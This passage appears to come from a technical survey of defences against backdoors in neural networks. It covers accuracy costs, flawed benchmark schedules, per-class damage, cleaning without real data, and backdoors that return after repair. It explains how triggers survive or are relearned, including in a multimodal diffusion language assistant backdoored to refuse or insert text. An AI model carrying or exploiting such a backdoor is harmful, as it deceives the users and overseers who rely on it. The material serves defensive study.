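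A defender who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor should care about both costs. If the probability of a backdoor is *p*, the expected loss is

$$(1-p)\times\text{tare}+p\times\text{reported cost}$$

A benchmark that tests only poisoned models measures the average change in clean accuracy when every model is poisoned (*p* = 1). In that case, Fine-Pruning raises clean accuracy by 0.22 points against BadNets. But it lowers the accuracy of unpoisoned models by 1.05 points, so if one model in ten is poisoned (*p* = 0.1), the average loss is about 0.9 × 1.05 − 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.92 points.

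### What the twin cannot settle

Xu and colleagues show that the data don't support treating the interaction as the clean accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. Fine-tuning illustrates the problem.

| | Before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Never-poisoned twin | 93.71% | 93.58% |
| Poisoned model | 91.65% | 90.64% |
| Difference | 2.06 | 2.94 |

The loss due to removal is the difference between the poisoned model's final accuracy and the final accuracy of an unpoisoned model that also started at 91.65%. If fine-tuning had lowered the unpoisoned model's accuracy by 0.13 points, as it did the twin's, the loss due to removal would be 1.01 − 0.13 = 0.88 points. If fine-tuning had instead raised it to the twin's final level of 93.58%, the loss would be the full 2.94 points.

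Testing this requires an unpoisoned model with lower accuracy, and the result depends on how the researcher lowers it. Xu and colleagues tried two ways on a similar network. If their estimates are applied to the figures above, the loss after subtracting the tare is 0.5 points with one and 2.0 with the other. For fine-tuning, NAD and ANP, this remaining loss is positive under all four assumptions. For Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning, SAU and I-BAU, its sign depends on the assumption. Averaged over the seven methods in the table, the reported loss is 2.34 points and the remaining loss is either 0.36 or 2.42. Xu and colleagues therefore publish the tare beside the reported loss and don't subtract it.

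### Poisoned models that start too low

Training usually starts with a high learning rate to make fast progress, then lowers it so the network can converge. BackdoorBench trains most of its poisoned models this way for 100 passes. For WaNet, Input-Aware and a third attack, BPP, its configuration first lowers the rate at pass 100, when training is already over. The original attacks used the same schedule in runs of 600 to 1,000 passes, and BackdoorBench shortened the runs without adjusting the schedule.

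These models are therefore under-trained. Xu and colleagues compared the attacks in 31 combinations of dataset, network and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in 30 of them the three attacks had the lowest clean accuracy. Fine-tuning then raises that accuracy. On the public CIFAR-10 leaderboard, poisoned models whose clean accuracy had differed by up to 31 points ended within 3.5 points of each other after fine-tuning or NAD. A defender who receives such a model does benefit, but the gain comes from finishing the training and does not mean that a backdoor can be removed without losing clean accuracy.

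To confirm the cause, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. The table shows the never-poisoned twins' accuracy before removal and their tare, which is the accuracy they lost through removal, averaged over fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD. A negative tare means that accuracy rose.

| Attack recipe | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy | Tare |
|---|---|---|---|
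| WaNet, as supplied | Never falls | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| WaNet, corrected | Falls | 94.18% | +0.78 |
| BadNets, as supplied | Falls | 93.71% | +0.50 |
| BadNets, altered | Never falls | 91.09% | −2.08 |

In 131 of 132 individual comparisons, the sign of the change in clean accuracy followed the training schedule, not the attack. For the poisoned WaNet models, the three methods' apparent gain shrank from 3.07 points to 0.25, which could be chance. Under-training the BadNets models also made removal harder. The three methods brought ASR to 5% or less in all 33 attempts on properly trained models, but in only 15 on under-trained ones.

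FT-SAM showed the same reversal, gaining 2.14 points on under-trained twins and losing 1.09 on properly trained ones. Under-training may also have inflated some of the averages in earlier sections. In tests, D3 lowered clean accuracy by about one point each for Blended, LF and SSBA, yet raised the average over seven attacks by 0.9. Under-trained WaNet and Input-Aware models would produce this pattern, although Xu and colleagues did not examine D3's figures.

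Xu and colleagues examined TSBD, which resets the weights that change most during unlearning. Its developers reported that average accuracy rose from 91.34% before removal to 91.70% after. Xu and colleagues ran the released code on never-poisoned twins of WaNet models. TSBD raised accuracy by 1.11 points on the under-trained twins and lowered it by 2.59 points on the properly trained ones. Without the two attacks whose models were under-trained, TSBD's average gain becomes a loss. Another method, CGD, raised accuracy by 2.43 points on the under-trained twins and lowered it by 0.41 points on the others.

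The damage the under-trained models did to the literature seems limited. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and cite BackdoorBench, and found only two, those on TSBD and CGD, whose claim to lose no accuracy depended decisively on these models. None of the 48 papers mentions that the models are under-trained. One person did the reading, and no second reader checked it.

A poisoned model can have low clean accuracy before backdoor removal for other reasons too. When Xu and colleagues raised the share of BadNets images from 5% to 20%, the reported loss of clean accuracy from removal fell for all eight methods, although they had expected it to rise. It fell because heavier poisoning had already lowered the accuracy from which they measured the loss.

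None of this changes the ranking of methods against a single attack, since they all start from the same poisoned model. When Xu and colleagues used the twin's accuracy as the reference for DER, none of 28 pairs of methods changed order. The starting accuracy matters when averaging over attacks, comparing the accuracy lost in removing different backdoors, or claiming an improvement over the poisoned model. DER turns the false gains into zeros, which hides the problem. In the leaderboard results that Xu and colleagues checked, this happened in 13 of 15 cases with under-trained models and in none of 25 with healthy ones.

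Xu and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with small convolutional networks, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to large models. Some of the patterns were inconsistent even within these experiments. For example, fine-tuning brought under-trained PreAct-ResNet18 networks to a common level of accuracy, but left networks with an older architecture 1.7 points apart.

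### PAR on a CLIP model without a backdoor

Singh and colleagues ran a similar check on PAR by applying it to OpenAI's original CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, which they had not poisoned. The table compares this model with the one with the striped-patch backdoor.

| Model | ImageNet before | ImageNet after | COCO retrieval before | COCO retrieval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 59.6% | 54.3% | 72.8% | 70.0% |
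| Striped patch | 57.6% | 53.0% | 73.1% | 70.2% |

PAR lowered the clean model's ImageNet accuracy by 5.3 points and the poisoned model's by 4.6. Across the eight attacks on this encoder, the loss ranged from 3.3 points for WaNet to 5.2 for BadCLIP, so the clean model lost slightly more than any of the poisoned ones. On COCO, the two models in the table lost almost the same amount. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from pushing the embeddings away and rebuilding them with 250,000 pairs, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

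But the clean CLIP differs from the backdoored one in more than the backdoor. The extra training that planted the backdoor used image-caption pairs from a different source than CLIP's original data, and the clean model never had that training. Even without the backdoor, the extra training could have lowered ImageNet accuracy from 59.6% to 57.6%. A matched control would have had the same extra training, with the 2,000 triggered images and their banana captions restored to the originals. Training one would have taken no more computation than the poisoning did.

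Without it, the data allow the same two readings as in the fine-tuning example. Comparing the losses suggests that the backdoor reduced the clean accuracy lost to PAR by 0.7 points, while comparing the final accuracies suggests that it lowered the model's clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Chance could account for much of either difference, because the striped-patch model's clean accuracy after PAR had a standard deviation of 0.6 points over three runs.

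Singh and colleagues poisoned a cleaned model again and then cleaned it a second time with PAR. It lost 5.5 points of clean accuracy, compared with 5.1 in the first cleaning. If PAR brought every model to a fixed level, as fine-tuning does with some small networks, a model that started at 53.7% should have lost little the second time. PAR seems to subtract about five points whatever the starting accuracy, which hints that comparing losses is the better reading and suggests that the backdoor added little or nothing to the loss. This evidence comes from one model and one trigger.

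For someone who downloads models that are mostly clean, the clean CLIP's loss of 5.3 points is the relevant figure.

Xu and colleagues also studied how well an ordinary clean model can replace the matched twin, which matters when the poisoned training set is not available. With a clean model trained by the same recipe, the typical error was 0.1 to 0.7 points for fine-tuning, NAD, Fine-Pruning and SAU, and 1.6 to 6.8 points for Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, ANP and ABL, whose results vary more between runs. They warn that a clean model trained by a different recipe can also introduce a systematic error. This warning applies to OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained by a different recipe from the poisoned models.

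### Losses on single classes

Even a cost measured against a perfect twin would be an average over all test images. Song and colleagues looked at what happens to each class. If *A*_c is the model's accuracy on class *c*, the change in that class and its preservation loss are

$$R_c=A_c(\text{after})-A_c(\text{before}),\qquad D_c=\max(0,\,-R_c)$$

The preservation loss is zero for a class that improves. The change in overall accuracy is the average of the class changes, each weighted by the class's share *w*_c of the test images:

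$$\Delta A_{\text{overall}}=\sum_c w_c R_c$$

Averaging can hide a loss in one class by diluting it or by offsetting it with a gain in another. If one of 100 equally large classes loses 25 points and the others stay the same, overall accuracy falls by only 0.25 points. If another class gains 25 points at the same time, overall accuracy doesn't change.

Song and colleagues summarise the losses with two numbers. The worst-class loss is the largest *D*_c, and the tail loss is the average *D*_c over the worst-hit 20% of classes. They tested six removal methods against BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB. The table shows some of their results, in percentage points.

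| Dataset, attack and method | Overall change | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware, D3 | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets, ANP | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet, ANP | +2.20 | 4.32 | 16.67 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets, ANP | −1.20 | 8.78 | 15.53 |
| GTSRB, Input-Aware, I-BAU | +0.69 | 6.60 | 25.19 |

D3's repair of the Input-Aware model did very well on the usual measures, with an ASR of 0.05% and a 0.72-point gain in overall accuracy, but the 20 worst-hit classes lost an average of 11.13 points each. The other 80 classes must have gained about 3.7 points each on average to produce the overall gain. That gain may be partly due to a weak start, because the Input-Aware model had the lowest clean accuracy of the three poisoned CIFAR-100 models, at 63.57%. D3 lowered overall accuracy by more than seven points on the other two.

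If many classes shift a little, the worst of the 100 is bound to show a large loss by chance. If the class changes followed a bell curve wide enough to produce D3's tail loss, the worst class would typically lose about 20 points, close to the 25 that D3's worst class lost. For ANP on the BadNets model, the same calculation gives about 21 points, but the worst class lost 52. D3 seems to have shifted many classes up and down, while ANP seems to have damaged one class in particular.

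That class was the backdoor's target. The neurons through which the trigger produces the target label probably also help to recognise real images of that class, so pruning them weakens both the backdoor and that recognition. On CIFAR-10, the target class lost 15.53 points, which accounts for more than the entire drop in overall accuracy because the other nine classes together gained slightly. ANP reduced accuracy most on the target class in every run for five of the nine combinations of dataset and attack.

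Other methods seldom did this. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and method for which Song and colleagues have results, the target was never the worst-hit class. In the WaNet tests on traffic signs, the target lost no accuracy under any method, but some other sign lost between 5 and 16 points. A defender who could identify the target and checked only that class would therefore miss most of the damage.

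The defender can't rely on a list of fragile classes either, because different methods harmed different classes. Song and colleagues compared the worst-hit classes for pairs of methods on a scale from 0 (no classes in common) to 1 (identical sets), and the median was 0.22. They did not repair models that had never been poisoned, so it remains unknown how much of the damage to individual classes is related to the backdoor.

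A defender can measure class-wise losses without knowing the trigger, and so can check a repaired model before deploying it. The measurement needs many labelled images, however. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, which gives a standard error of about five points for a class with 64% accuracy. A cleaning set with 5% of the training data has about 25 images per class, which doubles the error to about ten points. A loss of 52 points would stand out even then, but a loss of 15 could easily be mistaken for noise.

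## Removal without real training data

Checking a repaired model class by class takes many labelled images, and repairing it usually takes even more data. Most of the methods above use a cleaning set from the same source as the model's training data. A defender who downloads a model may have only a small set from that source, images from another source, synthetic images, or just the weights.

### Small and contaminated cleaning sets

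Singh and colleagues normally clean CLIP with 250,000 real image-caption pairs, but they also ran PAR on a ResNet-50 with fewer pairs. The table gives attack success rate and then clean performance, both in percent.

| Pairs | Striped patch, ImageNet | Striped patch, COCO | Striped overlay, ImageNet | Striped overlay, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 42.4 / 53.0 | 20.9 / 70.2 | 0.1 / 53.5 | 5.0 / 70.7 |
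| 100,000 | 56.0 / 48.8 | 22.0 / 66.6 | 0.5 / 48.1 | 4.0 / 65.6 |
| 50,000 | 76.8 / 48.4 | 64.4 / 69.3 | 13.4 / 48.4 | 7.0 / 68.7 |

With 100,000 pairs, PAR lowered ImageNet accuracy by another four to five points and removed no more of either backdoor. The striped patch still worked on more than half of the ImageNet images, though Singh and colleagues describe PAR as effective against it with this amount of data. CleanCLIP at its highest learning rate had done better on both measures, but with 250,000 pairs.

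Halving the set again hardly changed ImageNet accuracy and improved clean retrieval on COCO. But the patch's ASR rose by 21 points on ImageNet and nearly tripled on COCO, an increase that the clean results did not reveal.

Shorter training may explain part of the failure. If Singh and colleagues kept PAR's usual ten passes, the run with 50,000 pairs had about 240 training steps to move the embeddings instead of 1,200. More passes might then help, but they could overfit the small set.

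A cleaning set can also contain poisoned examples that the defender has missed. Singh and colleagues added 50 images with the striped overlay to the 250,000 clean pairs, or one in 5,000. PAR then lowered the ASR from 95.6% to 10.7%, and accuracy ended at 50.8%. When the set was clean, the ASR ended at 0.1% and accuracy at 53.5%.

The two-weight banana classifier suggests why such a small number of images matters. While the backdoor is intact, a triggered apple labeled "banana" has a score of 6, so the model already classifies it as a banana and the gradient on the trigger's weight is only 0.0025. Once training has reduced that weight to zero, the score is −4 and the gradient is 0.98. The missed examples therefore have the most influence when the backdoor is nearly gone. The striped overlay is one of the easiest triggers for PAR to remove, and Singh and colleagues did not repeat the test with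 a harder one.

### Real images from another source

The developers of D3 later studied the cleaning set itself. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, trained poisoned networks on 95% of a dataset and then tried seven removal methods with different cleaning sets, all of the same size. For CIFAR-10 they used five kinds:

- clean images that the network had already seen in training
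- the 5% of images they had held out
- images with altered brightness
- synthetic images from generative models
- ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR-10's size

Images already seen in training preserved the most accuracy but sometimes left the backdoor in place, for example when plain fine-tuning was used against the Blended attack. Wei and colleagues think unfamiliar images help in such cases because they push the weights further from their poisoned starting point. This agrees with the observation behind D3. Where familiar images already removed the backdoor, unfamiliar ones could raise or lower the ASR.

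The table shows ASR and then clean accuracy for BadNets on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues propose GIC (guided input calibration) as a correction.

| Cleaning images | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with GIC | FT-SAM | FT-SAM with GIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from CIFAR-10 | 1.9 / 88.7 | 1.5 / 89.1 | 1.2 / 90.2 | 1.6 / 90.3 |
| Altered brightness | 1.6 / 88.2 | 1.5 / 88.6 | 1.6 / 89.7 | 1.7 / 89.9 |
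| Synthetic | 3.2 / 86.2 | 1.7 / 87.6 | 0.8 / 87.8 | 1.6 / 90.0 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.7 / 76.4 | 1.1 / 85.1 | 0.8 / 79.7 | 1.3 / 87.0 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is low throughout the table, so the table mainly shows how unfamiliar images affect accuracy. Replacing held-out images with ImageNet photographs lowered accuracy by 12 points for fine-tuning and by more than 10 for FT-SAM. NPD inserts an extra layer to filter out the trigger's features. Both NPD and ANP change less of the network than fine-tuning and FT-SAM do, and they lost between 3.5 and 6.3 points.

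Against Blended, FT-SAM with ImageNet photographs left an ASR of 10.1% and an accuracy of 80.5%. In the tests of D3, FT-SAM with ordinary CIFAR-10 images left an ASR of 11.6% and an accuracy of 92.7%. The two experiments don't match exactly, but they suggest that using ImageNet photographs instead of CIFAR-10 images lowered accuracy by about 12 points and removed hardly any more of the backdoor.

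GIC alters each cleaning image before removal so that the poisoned model recognises it more confidently. For an image *x*ᵢ with the correct label *y*ᵢ, it solves

$$\min_{\lVert\epsilon_i\rVert_\infty\le 0.1}\;\ell\big(f(x_i+\epsilon_i),\,y_i\big)$$

GIC adds a small change *ε*ᵢ to each image to make the correct answer more likely, the reverse of an adversarial attack. The removal method then trains on the altered images. With ImageNet photographs, GIC recovered 8.6 points of accuracy for fine-tuning and 7.3 for FT-SAM. On Tiny ImageNet with synthetic images and a BadNets backdoor, it raised FT-SAM's accuracy from 15.4% to 39.6%. FT-SAM averaged 52.2% there with real images, so GIC closed about two-thirds of the gap.

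The model that guides this correction is poisoned, so adding something like the trigger may be the quickest way to raise its confidence on an image of the target class. In the two-weight classifier, raising the trigger feature by 0.1 adds 1 to a banana's score, while raising the banana feature by 0.1 adds only 0.4. Wei and colleagues therefore limit the size of the change, and they report that the altered images show no signs of poisoning even when the attack's own changes are slight.

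Their theorem gives less reassurance. For a classifier with two classes, it compares the features of a calibrated image with those of a training image *x*′ that the model classifies with the same confidence *p*:

$$\lVert\phi(g(x))-\phi(x')\rVert^2\le 4M^2-\frac{4}{\lVert W\rVert^2}\Big(\log\frac{1-p}{p}\Big)^2$$

Here *g*(*x*) is the calibrated image, *φ* gives its features, *M* is the maximum length of a feature vector, and *W* holds the final layer's weights. With *M* = 10, ‖*W*‖ = 1 and *p* = 0.99, the two feature vectors can still be 17.8 apart, out of a maximum of 20. The training image *x*′ could also be poisoned. The evidence for GIC is therefore the measured ASR, which changed little.

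### Synthetic images and captions for CLIP

Collecting 250,000 clean pairs requires either labelling images or finding every poisoned pair in an existing collection. Singh and colleagues therefore also ran PAR on SynthCLIP, a public set of captions paired with images generated by text-to-image diffusion models. They kept the threshold and training settings unchanged. The table shows the results for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, again with ASR first.

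| Trigger and cleaning set | ImageNet | COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Striped patch, 250,000 real pairs | 50.1 / 54.4 | 53.5 / 69.5 |
| Striped patch, 250,000 synthetic pairs | 15.9 / 50.0 | 22.6 / 71.0 |
| Striped patch, 500,000 synthetic pairs | 3.7 / 48.0 | 8.8 / 69.4 |
| Text overlay, 250,000 real pairs | 37.3 / 56.1 | 45.4 / 70.2 |
| Text overlay, 250,000 synthetic pairs | 5.9 / 49.5 | 15.1 / 70.2 |
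| Text overlay, 500,000 synthetic pairs | 5.2 / 49.3 | 11.0 / 70.2 |

On ImageNet, synthetic pairs removed far more of both backdoors but lowered accuracy by another four to seven points. They may be better at removing backdoors, or may only act like a stronger setting of the same method. For the striped patch, real pairs with a higher threshold had left an ASR of 40.6% and an accuracy of 52.3%. Extrapolating that trend to 50.0% accuracy suggests an ASR of roughly 30%, about twice the figure for synthetic pairs.

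On COCO, clean retrieval for the text overlay was 70.2% with either real or synthetic pairs, but the ASR was 45.4% with real pairs and 15.1% with synthetic ones. For the striped patch, 250,000 synthetic pairs gave higher clean retrieval and a lower ASR than real pairs did. Singh and colleagues suggest that SynthCLIP's captions may be better than those of their real pairs, which would help retrieval more than classification.

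On the ResNet-50, synthetic data were an adequate substitute for real data but had no such advantage. Singh and colleagues varied the threshold for both kinds of data with the striped patch and measured ImageNet accuracy. The two curves were similar, with slightly lower accuracy for synthetic pairs, and both kinds of data could remove the backdoor completely.

Two features of the set-up may favour synthetic data on the transformer. The real pairs came from the same collection as the pairs used to plant the backdoor, so the poisoned model already fitted them well and training on them put less pressure on it to change. PAR also measures its distance on the cleaning images, so a threshold of 2.15 on synthetic images doesn't determine how far the embeddings of real photographs move. Those embeddings may have moved further than in the runs with real pairs.

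Without real data, the defender still needs hundreds of thousands of synthetic images with matching captions, although a public set like SynthCLIP saves the work of generating them. The defender also has to trust the image generator, which was trained on real captioned images and could have a backdoor of its own. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 pairs doubled the training steps as well as the data, so it is unclear which of the two lowered the striped patch's ASR from 15.9% to 3.7%.

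### Recovering training images from a classifier

*Model inversion*, which privacy researchers usually treat as an attack, tries to recover information about a classifier's training images from its weights. In *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022) used it to make a cleaning set for I-BAU, which Chen and Zeng had helped develop. Their method, FRED, needs the poisoned classifier and a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on related public images. For a classifier of German traffic signs, they used a GAN trained on Chinese ones.

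The GAN's generator *G* turns a vector *z* into an image, and its discriminator *D* scores how realistic the image looks. Ordinary inversion searches for a *z* that produces a realistic image the classifier assigns to class *y*. The resulting images looked convincing, but I-BAU worked poorly with them. Chen and colleagues found two reasons.

Small perturbations easily changed the classifier's answers on these images. I-BAU's search then found such perturbations instead of something like the trigger. The loss on the images also depended strongly on the exact weights, so fine-tuning on them quickly lowered accuracy. FRED adds a penalty for each problem:

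$$\min_z\;-D(G(z))+\lambda_1L\big(f_\theta(G(z)),y\big)+\lambda_2\big\lVert\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(G(z)),y\big)\big\rVert_1-\lambda_3\cos\!\big(f_\theta(G(z)),\,f_\theta(G(z)+\delta)\big)$$

The third term favours images on which the weights are already close to optimal, as they are for real training images. The last term favours images on which the classifier's output stays the same under a perturbation *δ*. FRED chooses one *δ* for a whole batch to change the outputs as much as possible, and alternates between updating *δ* and *z*.

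The table shows results for German traffic signs with 20 images per class. Figures are percentages, with attack success rate (ASR) listed first. I-BAU is the removal method in every column.

| Attack | Real images | Ordinary inversion | FRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 5 / 94 | 16 / 81 | 5 / 94 |
| Input-Aware | 2 / 97 | 11 / 89 | 10 / 91 |
| Square patch | 1 / 96 | 10 / 86 | 6 / 94 |
| Blended | 8 / 96 | 48 / 82 | 22 / 92 |
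| Average of eight attacks | 4.5 / 96.6 | 21.9 / 88.1 | 7.1 / 93.0 |

Chen and colleagues describe FRED as mostly on a par with real images. On average, its ASR was close to the ASR with real images, but it lost 3.6 more points of accuracy and left almost three times as much of the Blended backdoor. It did much better than using the public images directly. When I-BAU trained on all of the GAN's Chinese signs, labelled by the poisoned classifier, accuracy after the WaNet attack fell to 26%.

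FRED's results depend on which public images the GAN is trained on. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with an Input-Aware backdoor, the ASR was 2% when the GAN was trained on Tiny ImageNet and 24% when it was trained on Caltech-256, the smallest of the collections. A few real images also help. In three tests, one real image per class plus 20 generated ones did at least as well as 20 real ones, whereas one real image per class alone left an ASR between 18% and 100%.

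### Whether the recovered images contain the trigger

If inversion reproduced the trigger in images of the target class, fine-tuning on them would strengthen the backdoor. Chen and colleagues trained a detector to recognise the triggers of several attacks, and it found none in 100 recovered images per class. They then adjusted the recovered images to resemble their triggered versions as closely as the generator allowed. The detector still found no trigger, apparently because a generator trained only on clean images can't produce one.

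The result held when some of the GAN's own training images contained a faint trigger. No recovered images contained the trigger at poisoning rates of 1% and 2%, and about 2% of them did at a rate of 50%.

They also offer a proof that a well-trained GAN can't generate triggered images. GAN training is a contest between generator and discriminator, and it ends at an equilibrium in which neither can gain by changing. The proof shows that a generator able to produce triggered images must be at least a certain distance from that equilibrium. The distance is proportional to

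$$\Big(\frac{1}{L\sqrt2}\Big)^{p}\,\frac{e^{-B^2/2}}{\Gamma(p/2+1)}$$

where *p* is the length of the vector *z*, *L* limits how fast the generated image can change with *z*, and *B* is the greatest size of *z* that still gives a meaningful image. For *p* = 100, *L* = 1 and *B* = 10, the expression is less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰. No real training run gets that close to equilibrium, so in practice the proof rules out nothing. The detector's results are the better evidence, and they cover only the triggers that Chen and colleagues tested.

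### Generative models that supply their own cleaning data

A poisoned generative model can produce a cleaning set without inversion. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) does this with diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many steps. The trigger is a pattern added to the starting noise, and the target is a particular image. The pattern shifts the noise's average, and the poisoned model has learned to carry that shift through every step.

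Elijah first looks for a pattern *τ* that the model treats in this way. With *M* for the network's output at the first step and *ε* for ordinary noise, it solves

$$\min_{\tau}\;\big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}[M(\epsilon+\tau)]-\lambda\tau\,\big\rVert$$

where *λ* is a constant, 0.5 for one common type of model. If adding *τ* makes the model generate nearly identical images from different noise, the model probably has a backdoor. Removal then reduces the difference between the outputs with and without the pattern:

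$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\lVert M_\theta(\epsilon+\tau)-M_\theta(\epsilon)\rVert\big]$$

Minimizing this loss can ruin the model. Suppose the average output is 0 for ordinary noise and 0.5*τ* for noise with the pattern. Training can close the gap by lowering the output for patterned noise to 0, but also by raising the output for ordinary noise to 0.5*τ*, which does the damage. To prevent this, An and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the poisoned model and use its output on ordinary noise as a reference.

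The repair also needs clean images, which the poisoned model can generate from ordinary noise. That noise is very unlikely to contain the trigger by chance. For example, if a trigger raised each of 100 pixels by one standard deviation, random noise would match it only if the average over those pixels were ten of its own standard deviations above the mean. An and colleagues tested 296 poisoned models and 151 clean ones. They report detection accuracy close to 100% and backdoor effects close to zero, without a significant loss of image quality. Repair with generated images worked about as well as repair with 10% of the real training data.

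The risk of passing on the backdoor is greater when the cleaning examples contain the trigger. In *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that answer questions about images by filling in a masked response over several rounds. Their defender has the whole poisoned training set but doesn't know which examples are poisoned. Their method, DiSP, uses the poisoned model to write a new response for every training example, then fine-tunes the model on these responses.

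On a triggered image, the poisoned model would simply repeat the attacker's response. DiSP prevents this by masking the parts of the image that most affect the first predictions. For image token *i*, the score is

$$s_i=\tfrac12\,\Delta e_i^{\top}J_i^{\top}F\,J_i\,\Delta e_i,\qquad F=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$$

where Δ*e*ᵢ is the change in the token's embedding when DiSP masks it, *J*ᵢ converts that into a change in the model's output scores, and *p* is the predicted distribution over words. The score approximates the resulting KL divergence. DiSP masks the highest-scoring 30% or 50% of tokens, depending on the model. Wan and colleagues compared it on LLaDA-V with a filter that removes every poisoned example perfectly before further training. The table gives ASR in percent.

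| Target behaviour | Poisoned model | Perfect filter | DiSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer | 98.5 | 95.0 | 1.0 |
| Inserting a fixed text | 92.5 | 74.5 | 0.5 |
| Describing a dog as a boat | 94.5 | 78.5 | 0.5 |

The perfect filter leaves only clean examples, so it fails for the same reason as ordinary fine-tuning. DiSP keeps the triggered images and pairs them with normal responses, examples a defender usually can't make. The model's score on MMMU, a test of questions about images, fell by less than 0.4 points in these experiments and by 0.8 points when the trigger was a patch of noise. DiSP also worked on a second model, LaViDa.

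Masking the right tokens was essential. When Wan and colleagues masked no tokens or masked them at random, the ASR stayed at 88% or more, so the poisoned model passed on its backdoor. They poisoned at least 10% of the training examples in every test, which gave DiSP many triggered images to relabel. At a much lower poisoning rate, there would be fewer corrected examples, and they might have less effect.

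### Pruning from the weights alone

Channel Lipschitz pruning, or CLP (2022), uses no images at all. It calculates how sensitive each channel of a network can be to its input and prunes the most sensitive ones. A channel is the output of one filter. A function *F* has Lipschitz constant *K* if *K* is the smallest number for which

$$\lVert F(x)-F(x')\rVert\le K\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for all inputs *x* and *x*′. For a linear function, *K* is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, also called the spectral norm, so the weights alone are enough to calculate it. CLP assumes that the channels responsible for a backdoor have unusually large constants, because a small trigger has to produce a large effect.

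Suppose two channels each read four pixels, one with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the other with (3, 0, 0, 4). The spectral norm of a single row of weights is its length, which is 1 for the first channel and 5 for the second. A faint trigger that changes the pixels by (0.3, 0, 0, 0.4) raises the first channel's output by 0.35 and the second's by 2.5. Pruning channels with a norm above 3 would remove the second channel and most of the trigger's effect.

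A stronger trigger can work without a sensitive channel. Changing every pixel by 2.5 raises the first channel's output by 5, twice the change the faint trigger caused in the second channel. An attacker could build a backdoor on the first channel, whose constant of 1 would look normal.

Chen and colleagues saw this pattern when comparing CLP with FRED on traffic signs. CLP matched FRED against two attacks with nearly invisible triggers, leaving an ASR of 1% to 2% and an accuracy of 94%. It failed against three attacks whose triggers change the input more. For Blended, the ASR was still 85% and accuracy fell to 75%. For a smooth pattern over the whole image, the ASR fell to 2% but accuracy fell to 18%. For WaNet, CLP left an accuracy of 1% and an ASR of 99%, about what a model would score by giving every image the target label.

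Yang and colleagues also included CLP as a baseline when they tested OrthoPurify on vision-language assistants. The singular values of their poisoned updates were almost the same as those of a clean update, so a method that looks for unusually large singular values would find little in such a model.

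## Whether the backdoor is gone or only suppressed

An attack success rate (ASR) near zero means the original trigger no longer produces the target with the model's current weights. The features that respond to the trigger may still be there, and a small change to the weights or the trigger may be enough to reconnect them to the target, which researchers call reactivation.

The two-weight banana classifier shows why ASR can't measure the risk. With its poisoned weights of (4, 10), it gave an apple with the trigger a score of 6. The three models below all give that apple a negative score, so each has an ASR of zero. They also score clean photographs identically, because they have the same first weight. The last column shows how many training steps on triggered apples labelled "banana" it takes for the trigger to work again, at a learning rate of 0.1.

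| Model | Weights | Score of a triggered apple | Steps until the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | (5, 4) | −1 | 8 |
| Never poisoned | (5, 0) | −5 | about 30 |
| Repaired and pushed further | (5, −4) | −9 | about 50 |

Any model will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples, including a model that was never poisoned before. The backdoor's return after retraining on such examples is therefore evidence that part of it remained only if the cleaned model relearns it faster than a never-poisoned control learns it.

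### Retraining on a few triggered images

Min and colleagues call a repaired model's resistance to reactivation *post-purification robustness*. To measure it, they repaired poisoned CIFAR-10 networks and then trained them for five passes over 1,000 images, one to ten of which carried the trigger and the target label. They tested five removal methods, including their own, FST. Another, BTI, reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to give correct labels when it is present.

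They also ran two controls, a network that had never been poisoned and one that underwent "exact purification", in which the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes on triggered images with their correct labels. The table shows ASR in percent for a ResNet-18. PAM, in the last row, is the remedy Min and colleagues propose.

| Model | Average before retraining | BadNets after | Blended after | SSBA after | Label-consistent after |
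|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Exact purification | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 100 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 100 | 100 | 94.0 | 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 100 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 |
| FST | 0.7 | 100 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 |
| BTI | 1.5 | 100 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100 |
| PAM | 2.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 8.3 |

All of these models looked equally safe before retraining. Afterwards, the backdoor had returned in every network repaired by the five existing methods, while the never-poisoned network had barely learned it. Clean accuracy stayed above 91% throughout, so a user who fine-tuned a repaired model on slightly contaminated data would have no warning that the backdoor had returned.

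The result doesn't hold in every case. On a ResNet-50 repaired with I-BAU, the ASR for BadNets came back to only 17.9%, compared with 4.1% in the control. When Min and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images instead of 5%, a network that ANP had cleaned of Blended reached an ASR of only 0.8% after retraining. This was below the control's 2.8%, so the test found no residue.

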